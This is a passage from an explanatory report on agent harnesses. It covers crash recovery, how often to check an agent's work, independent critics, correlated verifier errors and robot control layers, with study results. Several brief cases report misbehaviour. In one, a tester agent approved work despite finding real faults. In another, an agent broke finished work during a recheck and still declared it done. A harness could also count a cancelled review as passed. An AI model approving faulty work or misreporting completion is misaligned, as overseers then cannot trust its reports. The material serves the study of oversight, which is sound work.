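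Trofimov and Novikov also had one small model supply the keys in a 17-episode pilot. This did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new keys. Stronger models did better in Li's tests, keeping the original key in 432 resent requests and changing it in only two. Those agents usually repeated a single call, which is easier than rewriting a whole block of code.

The harness could instead derive a key from the content of each request. This would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched legitimate actions in 30 episodes. For example, if an agent empties a cart and later needs the same product again, the second request looks like a duplicate.

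Some harnesses use durable execution, which keeps a record outside the model so that the agent doesn't have to start over after a crash. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders stock, waits two days for a manager's approval and then waits three weeks for delivery. The runtime, the software that executes the agent's program, records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again but uses the recorded results instead of repeating the completed steps, so the agent doesn't place a recorded order twice.

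Durable execution lets an agent recover from an interruption, but it doesn't correct a bad decision. If the agent ordered the wrong part, the runtime preserves that order as reliably as a correct one. Recovery can also go wrong if the process crashes after the supplier receives the order but before the runtime records the result, because the runtime then has no record that the order went through.

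Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this gap by replaying recorded model outputs through a harness and crashing it at chosen moments. One version of the harness kept a durable record and used keys but did not check the outside service after a crash. It created no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full version, which did check the service, recovered in all 300 recovery trials but handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

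A harness can avoid some repairs by delaying actions that affect the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, which holds outgoing actions in an outbox, checks them together and then releases them. An agent can revise an order in the outbox several times before the supplier sees it. This works only for actions that can wait. If the agent needs the supplier's reply to continue, it has to send the message first.

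## How often should the outer loop run?

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work the agent has to redo. Frequent checks catch errors sooner, but each one takes time and tokens that the agent could have used on the task. Under simple assumptions, a short calculation gives the interval between checks that minimizes the total overhead from checks and rework.

### Deriving the best interval

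Suppose an agent makes an error with probability *p* at each step, and a reviewer checks its work after every *k* steps. Each check takes as much work as *V* ordinary steps. Assume the reviewer catches every error, and that any error invalidates all the work since the last check, so the agent has to redo those *k* steps.

Spread over the stretch, the check costs *V*/*k* per step. The stretch contains an error with a probability of about *pk*, if *pk* is small, and redoing it takes *k* steps. The expected rework is therefore *pk*² steps per stretch, or *pk* per step. Together, the two costs give the overhead for each step of useful work:

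*V*/*k* + *pk*

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. Their product is always *Vp*, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting *V*/*k* = *pk* gives *k* = √(*V*/*p*), with an overhead of 2√(*Vp*). If a check takes as much work as one step and the agent errs on 1% of steps, the best interval is 10 steps. The overhead is then about 20%, half for checks and half for rework.

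This formula slightly understates the work required, because the agent may fail again when it redoes a stretch. Zhao and colleagues derived an exact formula in their analysis of the resources agent harnesses use. Each attempt takes *k* + *V* units of work and succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a useful step takes (1 + *V*/*k*) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ units on average. The table compares the two formulas for *V* = 1 and *p* = 0.01.

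| Steps between checks | Overhead from checks | Overhead from rework | Approximate total | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 101% | 102% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 52% | 69% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 101% | 176% |

Overhead changes little near the best interval, so a harness designer needs only a rough idea of the error rate. Misestimating *p* by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the overhead from about 20% to 25%. Very long intervals are riskier than the approximation suggests, because a long stretch may need several attempts. The best interval also grows slowly as agents improve, because of the square root. If errors become a hundred times rarer, it is only ten times as long.

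Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers, where the model made an error on about 4.9% of steps. A program served as a perfect checker, and they counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Among the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively took the least total work, as the formula had predicted. When a check counted as one step, the total work, calculated from the measured numbers of attempts, was about 34 steps with a check after every step, 24 with a check after every four, and 35 with a check only at the end.

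The result confirms the calculation for a task built to fit most of its assumptions. Even here, the model's error rate varied sharply between points in the chain. Zhao and colleagues proved that when the error rate varies, the true cost still lies between the formula's values for the lowest and highest rates. However, few everyday tasks come with a perfect checker.

### When nobody sees the error happen

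Engineers met the same problem decades earlier with long-running programs that could lose all their work to a hardware failure. Such a program periodically saves its state so that it can restart from the last save. In 1974, John Young showed that the best interval between saves is approximately √(2*CM*), where *C* is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. If a save takes 5 minutes and the machine fails once a day on average, the program should save every two hours.

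Young's formula gives an interval √2 times as long as the one above because it assumes that failures are noticed immediately, as when a machine crashes. On average, a crash comes halfway between two saves, so it destroys only half an interval of work. The rework term falls to *pk*/2, and the best interval becomes √(2*V*/*p*). In the agent example, that is 14 steps instead of 10.

John Daly refined the formula in 2006, partly to allow for failures during saving and restarting. In the daily-failure example, his version shortens the interval only from two hours to 1 hour 57 minutes.

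A program keeps computing after a silent error, so all the work in that interval is lost by the time a check finds the error. If the 5 minutes cover both a check and a save, the best interval falls from two hours to about 85 minutes. A program that saves without checking can also store the error and restore it later, which cannot happen in Young's setting.

Most agent errors that matter are closer to silent errors than to crashes. Saving every few steps makes rollback possible, but the agent has to know which saved state came before the error. If it can identify the faulty step, it can keep the work before that step and redo only the rest. It then loses, on average, about half the work done between outer-loop runs, as it would after a crash, so good diagnosis allows the outer loop to run less often.

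If the reviewer misses some errors, checks should come more often. Suppose each check has an independent chance *d* of catching any error still in the work. An error then survives for 1/*d* checks on average and spoils about *k*/*d* steps, so the best interval becomes √(*Vd*/*p*). In the running example, a reviewer who catches half the errors each time should check every 7 steps, with an overhead of about 28%. The agent must also keep several saved states, because the latest may contain an error the reviewer missed.

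### What a check costs

The derivation treats the effort of a check as fixed, but part of it usually depends on how much work the reviewer has to read. If reading each step of the record takes effort *v*, the total reading effort is the same at any interval. Checking less often saves only the fixed effort, such as rereading the task or starting a test environment. If checks required no fixed effort, the agent should check after every step, as Zhao and colleagues also found.

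Unnecessary replanning also wastes steps. Suppose the reviewer wrongly orders a new plan in one check out of ten, and each of these new plans wastes 20 steps. This adds an average of 2 steps per check. If the check itself takes one step, the total is 3 steps, and the best interval between checks rises from 10 steps to about 17. A check that uses very few tokens can therefore still waste too many steps to run often.

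A harness can limit this drawback by checking the work against the goal often but rarely replacing the plan, as the state-by-state design described earlier does.

### Bold and cautious agents

A plan can go out of date even if the agent executes it perfectly. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this using a simulated grid called Tileworld. Holes appear on the grid and later vanish, and the agent scores points by reaching them in time. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step.

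Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents wasted time on planning. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they could abandon a hole that had vanished and take advantage of a new one. In the interval formula, change in the environment adds to the rate at which a plan goes wrong. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and outside events upset its plan on another 3%, it should check every 5 steps, instead of the 10 that would suit its own errors alone.

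A theorem in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, seems to favour running the outer loop often. It applies to agents that choose among subplans, each with its own rule for when to stop. Normally the agent follows a subplan until it ends. The theorem shows that expected value never falls, from any starting point, if the agent instead compares the value of continuing with the value of stopping and choosing again at every step, and interrupts the subplan whenever continuing is worth less. Each interruption replaces a worse continuation with a better one, and later interruptions can only add to the gain.

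The theorem requires correct values, and it ignores the resources the comparison uses. An agent with unreliable judgement can do much worse by reconsidering. An agent halfway between two equally good exits, each five steps away, arrives in 5 steps if it picks one and keeps going. If it chooses again after every step and its judgement is pure noise, it takes 25 steps on average. Each reversal undoes progress, even though no single step was a mistake.

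### Experiments on how often to replan

Language models sometimes behave like the agent between the exits. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at fixed intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, or not at all. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and on a maze-like graph that it could only partly see. In both, performance peaked at an intermediate frequency. An agent that planned at every step used more tokens and did worse. On the graph, it also retraced its steps more than any of the others, which suggests that it kept abandoning its earlier plans.

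Paglieri and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text-based game, although the shape of the curve varied. Backtracking may not be the only cause. They suggest that repeated planning also lengthens the text the model works from and distracts it from what matters.

Two other experiments give different answers:

| Experiment | New plan every | Success | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
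| BabyAI grid world, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 step | 68.2% | 15.8 steps |
| | 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 steps |
| | 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 steps |
| GAIA questions, GPT-4.1 | 1 step | 53.3% | $0.705 |
| | 2 steps | 57.6% | $0.834 |
| | 4 steps | 53.3% | $0.772 |

The BabyAI results come from *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The agent writes a plan for the whole task and can revise the remaining steps after each action. When it updated the plan less often, success fell steadily and runs became longer. Planning added only roughly 20–30% to the tokens used per step. If an update uses a quarter as many tokens as a plain step, a run with updates at every step uses as many tokens as about 20 plain steps, compared with 26 for a run with updates every five steps.

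This comparison favours frequent updates, because Lu and colleagues trained the model to update its plan at every step, then tested it at intervals it had not been trained on. The success figure for updates at every step is also the same as the agent's main BabyAI score, which rewards short runs as well as completed tasks. The difference in training may explain much of the disagreement with Paglieri and colleagues, whose model was not specially trained to plan. Constant revision does less harm when the revisions are good, and a planner that keeps most of the old plan is less likely to reverse direction.

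The OPPO AI Agent Team's *Efficient Agents* (2025) found that accuracy on GAIA was highest when the agent replanned every two steps, but the lead was 7 of 165 questions, which could easily be chance. Replanning at every step cost the least per correct answer, at $1.32 (cost divided by accuracy), compared with about $1.45 at the other two intervals. It was also the cheapest by the study's own cost measure, which gives lower figures. Runs were limited to 12 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks that take hundreds.

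All three experiments varied how often an agent replans. None varied how often a reviewer looked for errors while the plan stayed fixed, so they do not test the square-root formula directly. They show that the best replanning frequency depends on the quality of the plans and the resources needed to make them, and that more planning can make an agent perform worse.

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) is an observational study of how agents check data. It followed 106 agents built on nine models, as an epidemiological cohort, through 20 data-analysis tasks each. A check counted when an agent inspected the data before choosing a rule for analysing it, for example to see whether the units were valid. Agents gave a wrong answer, or none, on 30% of tasks.

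Agents that had more often checked the data before an analysis in earlier tasks did better on the next one. Each standard deviation of extra checking was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a wrong or missing answer (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98), after adjustment for the model and the task. That is equivalent to an error rate of about 26% instead of 30%. Nobody assigned the agents to check more or less, so another difference between them could explain the link. Checking also fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten, while the error rate fell slightly from 31% to 29%. These checks are part of the inner loop, so the study cannot show how often an outer loop should run.

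### When a person does the checking

The interval between checks matters more when a person does the checking, because each check takes up their time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. After finding a bad result, these users typically read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

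The researchers used this pattern to build a model that calculates where to ask for confirmation. For every possible pair of checkpoints, it adds up the expected time for confirming, finding the error and redoing the work. It works backwards from the end of the task, so it has already computed the best schedule for the later steps when it evaluates an early checkpoint.

The square-root formula gives answers similar to the full model's. In their simulation of an image-editing task, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, the agent takes 10 seconds to redo a step, and the user takes 3 seconds to inspect one. After an error, the user inspects about half the steps in the interval to find the first mistake, and the agent redoes about half. Together, this adds about 6.5 seconds for each step in the interval. At a 9% error rate, the best interval is √(10 / (0.09 × 6.5)), or about 4 steps. At 1%, the formula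 gives about 12 steps, and the best schedule in the full model has only one confirmation, at the end of the 16-step task. At 30% or more, the best schedule in the full model has a confirmation after nearly every step.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people monitor simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people confirmed at the points the model chose, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, since people had fewer steps to think about.

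Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. A late error leaves little work to redo, so the earlier confirmations are mostly wasted.

The study probably overstates the average benefit. Every run in the timing comparison contained an error, but with the step accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, an intermediate check only takes up time. The study also compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people would do worse with evenly spaced checks. In the researchers' simulations, randomly placed checks came close to the model's result when the number of checks was about right.

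Placement matters more when some steps are riskier than others. In another simulation, four steps in the middle of a task had an error rate of 25%, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere. The model placed its checkpoints closer together around those steps. It also spaced them further apart towards the end when later confirmations took longer, and a fixed interval can't make either adjustment.

### Fixed schedules and event triggers

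Most of the harnesses described earlier start a review after an event, such as a stall. No reviews run while work goes well, which saves compute if the harness can detect the event without much processing.

The interval formula shows that combining triggered reviews with scheduled checks can reduce overhead. In the earlier example, the agent errs on 1% of steps and each check takes one step. Suppose three-quarters of its errors produce an immediate signal, such as an error message, that triggers a review. The scheduled checks then have to catch only the remaining quarter, so the best interval doubles to 20 steps and their overhead, including rework, halves to 10%. The triggered reviews and the steps redone because of them add about 1.5%. Even if the signal also appears on 5% of correct steps and triggers a needless review each time, the total is still below the 20% for a schedule alone.

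Triggers cannot entirely replace the schedule, because some errors give no signal until it is too late to correct them, as in many of the failed terminal runs described earlier. A harness can also use triggers that do not depend on a visible problem, such as the end of a subtask.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested event triggers. Bold agents did better if they dropped a plan when its target hole vanished. This kind of trigger takes little computation because it depends on one fact that the plan needs. An agent that reconsidered after every change would be nearly as cautious as one that replans at every step.

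The model can also decide when to replan. According to Paglieri and colleagues, an agent should replan when the expected improvement outweighs the added tokens, delay and instability. The expected improvement grows as a plan ages and jumps after a surprising observation. Simply telling models to plan only when necessary did not work, because they tended to plan either always or never.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 example games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for the tokens generated in plans. The trained model slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379) and generated 85% fewer tokens. When the researchers skipped the example games and used reinforcement learning alone, the model that could plan did worse than one that never planned. The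 results come from a game with a clear score, which gave the model reliable feedback on when to plan.

A check before an action that the agent cannot undo is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a mistake, multiplied by the damage the mistake would do, exceeds the work the check takes. Suppose an agent is about to send a contract, there is a 1% chance that the recipient is wrong, and the mistake would be as bad as losing 500 steps of work. The expected loss is 5 steps. A one-step check that catches half of such mistakes would save 2.5 steps on average, so it is worthwhile even if the last scheduled review was only a step ago. Zhou and colleagues suggest making such checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

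## Who should check, and what should the checker see?

The agent that did the work is the quickest reviewer, because it already knows the task and what it changed. But it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error. A separate critic starts without the agent's assumptions but needs time to work out what the agent did. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared both options on the same tasks.

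### Seventeen ways to organise a check

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 designs with seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The designs fall into four groups:

- Initial instructions tell the agent, before it starts, to run its finished work the way a user would and fix any defects.
- Reminders arrive while the agent is working, either after each edit or every third turn after the first edit, and tell it to run what it has changed.
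- Completion gates reopen the work when the agent tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect or run its changes, while others simply state that the task is not complete.
- Independent review passes the finished work to a critic with a fresh context. The critic can run commands in the agent's workspace but may not change the work. If it objects, the agent revises the work once, and the harness accepts the result without another review.

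Qwen3.7-Plus was the critic for all seven models. It reviewed the work only at the end, so the experiment compares reviewers, not how often they check.

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, and each model attempted each task three times. Without these designs, the models succeeded in an average of 55.1% of Terminal-Bench trials and 70.9% of SWE-bench trials. The table shows the range of average changes within each group, in percentage points, and the cost relative to a run without the design.

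| Group | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× for gates that reject the work | 1.48–1.56× for gates that reject the work |
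| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

Independent review gave the largest gains. It added little cost, partly because the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs less than a quarter as much per output token as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the models it reviewed. But Qwen3.7-Plus costs four times as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash, so review isn't cheap relative to every agent.

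Periodic reminders raised overall accuracy by 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.1 on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement on Terminal-Bench came from the two Qwen models, and more than half of the improvement on SWE-bench came from MiniMax-M2.5. Two models each lost 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and one lost 1.1 on SWE-bench, but each of these losses amounts to a single trial.

The gates that reject the work send the same message whether or not the work is sound, so they raise a false alarm on every correct solution that reaches them. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench, so agents fixed more solutions than they broke. On SWE-bench, the best of these gates did almost as well as the best critic, but cost about one and a half times as much as an ordinary run.

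**How far to trust the differences.** Each benchmark contributed only about 30 tasks, which the researchers chose to cover a range of difficulty. If every trial independently had a 55% chance of success, the difference between two designs on Terminal-Bench would have a standard error of about 7.7 points for one model and 2.9 points for the average of seven models. A 3-point gap between two averages could easily be chance, but a 9.5-point gain probably is not. The true error from repeating trials may be smaller, because agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. However, the estimate leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

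Some of the baselines may also have been low by chance. Both Qwen models improved on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, and MiniMax-M2.5 did the same on SWE-bench. These models may benefit from any prompt to check their work, but a low baseline would produce the same pattern by inflating every gain. It would have less effect on the comparison between a critic and a reminder.

Review also did best on a third set of 18 visual tasks, such as building a game or a 3D scene. Human raters compared each result with one from an ordinary run, without knowing which was which. The win rate minus the loss rate was 13 to 24 points for independent review, 3 for a completion gate, and −3 for both initial instructions and reminders. Much of the lead came from Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 71 to 92 with a critic. The other six models averaged about 4 to 13 points, depending on the review design.

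### A missed date and an altered web page

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines that contain an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the date came after the address. In a run without review, all 39 tests in the agent's final set passed, but the work failed the benchmark.

In a run with review, the agent again declared a faulty pattern finished. The critic made its own list of eight requirements from the task and tried to break the pattern. It tested the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", found no match, and told the agent that the pattern failed when the date came first. The agent's first correction also failed, but it kept debugging and eventually passed.

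In another run, MiniMax-M2.5 found this fault without a separate critic. After a completion gate reported that the task was unfinished, the agent tried a line with the date first and fixed the pattern. But a critic can give the agent a specific failure to work on, whereas the gate leaves the agent to guess what might be wrong.

Rechecking can also damage finished work. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a Git server that publishes two branches as web pages, each with a specified text. It had built and tested the server when a completion gate prompted it to run everything again as a user would. The agent added test text to both pages, confirmed that the server published it, and finished without restoring the required text. The result failed the benchmark. In a run without the gate, the same model reset the pages after testing and passed. The server was probably sound before the recheck, but nobody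 scored it at that point.

A critic that tests in the live workspace could cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues told their critic to keep its test files in a temporary folder and never alter the work. If the harness can copy the workspace, testing the copy would be safer.

The agent also needs time to act on the critic's findings. In one run, the critic correctly reported that cancelled jobs did not finish cleaning up, but GLM-5.2 reached the 45-minute limit before it could complete a repair.

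### What the critic should read

In two of the four review designs, the critic read the task and a list of the agent's changes. In the other two, it also read the trajectory, which records the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. The designs also differed in how the critic chose what to test. A task-first critic worked from the task's requirements, while a claim-guided critic also tried to disprove the agent's assumptions and claims of success.

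| What the critic read | How it chose what to test | Accuracy, Terminal-Bench | Accuracy, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Claim-guided | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| Changes | Task-first | 62.0% | 77.5% |
| Trajectory | Claim-guided | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Trajectory | Task-first | 64.6% | 74.9% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. On the visual tasks, critics that read only the changes did better (21 points to 13 when the harness did not require them to look at the rendered result). Reading the trajectory also raised the critic's cost by 29–43% on the coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default.

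That recommendation suits tasks whose results are in files. In the "Alex Turner" run, a list of changed files would have shown neither the renamed account nor the message to the wrong colleague. A critic reviewing work done in outside services needs a record of the agent's actions or access to the services.

It also helps if the critic can look beyond the changes and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the changes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing more code from the effect of running it.

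Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss some faults to keep false alarms low, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. The reviewer's comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written code. The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so a critic doesn't have to be a different model to be useful.

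A fresh context seems to help less on its own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 short programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews in a new session found 27% of the errors, while single reviews in a session with the full history found 28%. The new-session reviews raised fewer false alarms, but their lead on a combined score was small enough to be chance. A second review in the original session gave clearly worse results than a review in a new one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how well a fresh session catches the model's own mistakes.

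The instruction to run tests doesn't by itself explain the critic's success either. A completion gate that told agents to run their work raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 0.5 on SWE-bench. A gate that told them to reread their work raised accuracy by 0.7 and 0.5 points, respectively. The critic had a fresh context and ran its own tests, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a critic that could only read.

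A critic may also need instructions to be strict. Anthropic describes a 2026 harness in which one Claude agent built web applications and another tested them by clicking through the pages. In early runs, the tester found real faults, decided they were unimportant, and approved the work. The developer revised the tester's prompt several times, and found it much easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. This is one developer's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

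### Why shared blind spots weaken a second opinion

Suppose an agent produces 100 faulty pieces of work. In 40 of them it made a slip, which a critic catches 90% of the time. In the other 60 it misread a requirement, and the critic catches only 5% of these because it tends to misread the requirement the same way. The critic finds 36 slips and 3 misreadings, or 39 of the 100 faults.

Adding three critics with the same blind spot raises the total to about 51, because the four together catch nearly every slip but only 11 of the misreadings. If each critic had an independent 39% chance of catching any fault, the four would catch 86. One test that exposes half of all faults, including half of the misreadings, could replace the three extra critics. It would find about 30 of the 61 faults the first critic missed, for a total of about 70.

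*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same effect by giving each error its own probability of getting past a check. Errors for which this probability is close to 100% get past almost any number of similar checks. A critic can do well on random errors and still miss the ones a particular agent tends to make, so its detection rate has to be measured on that agent's own errors.

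Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they do so separately with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model is wrong on 10% of false claims and another on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. If the weaker model also makes every error the stronger one makes, both are wrong on 5%, and the weaker model catches none of the stronger one's errors.

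Choosing a critic from another model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example above, this lower correlation would reduce shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times the rate for independent errors. In the study, the rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, but with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

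Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

A critic may also become less useful as agents improve. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used the same verifier to check maths solutions from progressively stronger models. The verifier missed a larger share of the errors as the models got stronger.

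The results of Zhang and colleagues show no clear effect from using a critic of the same model family as the agent. Their critic was a Qwen model, so shared blind spots might have made it less useful to the two Qwen agents. Averaged over the four review designs, those agents gained 15 and 10 points on Terminal-Bench, more than any of the other five models. On SWE-bench they gained only 1 and 4 points, while the others gained between 0 and 17. The experiment used only one critic, so it can't show whether one from another family would have done better.

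A test produces new evidence, whereas a second opinion usually relies on the same evidence as the first. In another Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL accounting program in Python, and its version passed its own tests. The critic ran both programs on a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original left out, which made the file one byte too long. The agent reproduced the problem and fixed it. Neither model needed to know this detail of COBOL in advance, because the old program supplied the correct output.

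A critic's tests, like the agent's own, can share the agent's misreading of the task. To expose it, the critic may need an example from the user, an older program to compare with, or an answer to a question.

A fresh observation can correct a false belief shared by the agent and its critics in the same way. In the "Alex Turner" run, checking the user directory once could have corrected the error, no matter how many critics had accepted the agent's notes.

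### More rounds or more critics?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of review on Terminal-Bench, using claim-guided critics that read the changes. They tried several rounds of review, with the critic examining the work again after each revision. They tried several critics too, each examining the same version separately, and a single objection sent it back.

| Review | Accuracy | Total cost per trial |
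|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two critics | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Extra review seems to help, but the sample is too small to rank the larger settings by accuracy. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent received all the objections together and revised once. Only additional rounds check whether the revision worked, but they don't help every agent. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

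The extra critics were all the same model, so they probably missed many of the same faults. They may still have helped because each chose its own tests, and one test can be enough to expose a fault. But extra critics also raise more false alarms. If each of four critics independently rejects 10% of sound solutions, about 34% of sound solutions will get at least one rejection.

Adding judges to a voting panel helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ), where *n* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only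 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were also equivalent to about 2.6 votes.

The harness should also confirm that each review was completed. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fault in which a harness could count a cancelled review as complete, so the agent would appear to have passed it.

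### Checks within a team of agents

When several agents share a task, how they exchange results determines who can catch an error. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

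The table shows the study's error amplification factor, which uses run records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The last column shows each team's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Structure | Error amplification | Average success | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
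| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

Independent teams had an amplification factor of 17.2, but their failure rate was only 18% higher than a single agent's. The other teams failed about as often as a single agent. The ranking by amplification factor still suggests that checking results before combining them stops some errors from spreading. However, once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams and tasks, the factor by itself did not predict success.

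The orchestrator did catch some kinds of mistake. Single agents left out information they had already established 16–25% of the time, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But all the systems had the same total token budget, so coordination left fewer tokens for the task. The centralised team took about 28 turns on average, while the single agent took 7.

Whether centralised teams helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could examine company filings, news and operations separately, they raised success from 35% to 63%. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the last, they lowered it from 57% to 28%. They also did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench (28% against 34%) and slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified (51% against 52%), although each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks from these two benchmarks.

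These results are consistent with the gains from independent review. Zhang and colleagues left one agent in charge of the whole task and added a critic at the end, at extra cost. An orchestrator also divides the task and passes information between workers, which can introduce errors. For work that doesn't split naturally into parts, the evidence therefore better supports using one agent with a separate critic.

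## Does replanning correct physical errors in robots?

The two loops are easy to tell apart in a robot because a controller sends commands to the motors many times a second, while a slower planner decides what the robot should do next. Replanning can correct a physical error if the robot can still recover and the planner can detect what went wrong. Replanning does little if the arm can't make the required movement.

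### Which layer can correct which error?

Robot systems usually have three layers. The lowest, motor control, turns camera images and joint positions into small movements. In many recent robots, a vision-language-action model (VLA) does this, producing motor commands from images and a short instruction such as "pick up the cup". The middle layer consists of skills, which are complete actions such as picking up the cup. The top layer is a task planner, usually a model that handles both images and text, which chooses the next skill.

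| Layer | What it controls | Errors it can correct | Errors beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Small movements, many times a second | A slipping grasp or an object that shifts slightly | An object that has already fallen |
| Skill | One short action, such as picking up a cup | A missed grasp, by trying again | An object that is hidden or too far away |
| Task plan | The choice and order of skills | A failed skill or a wrong order of tasks | A movement that none of the skills can make |

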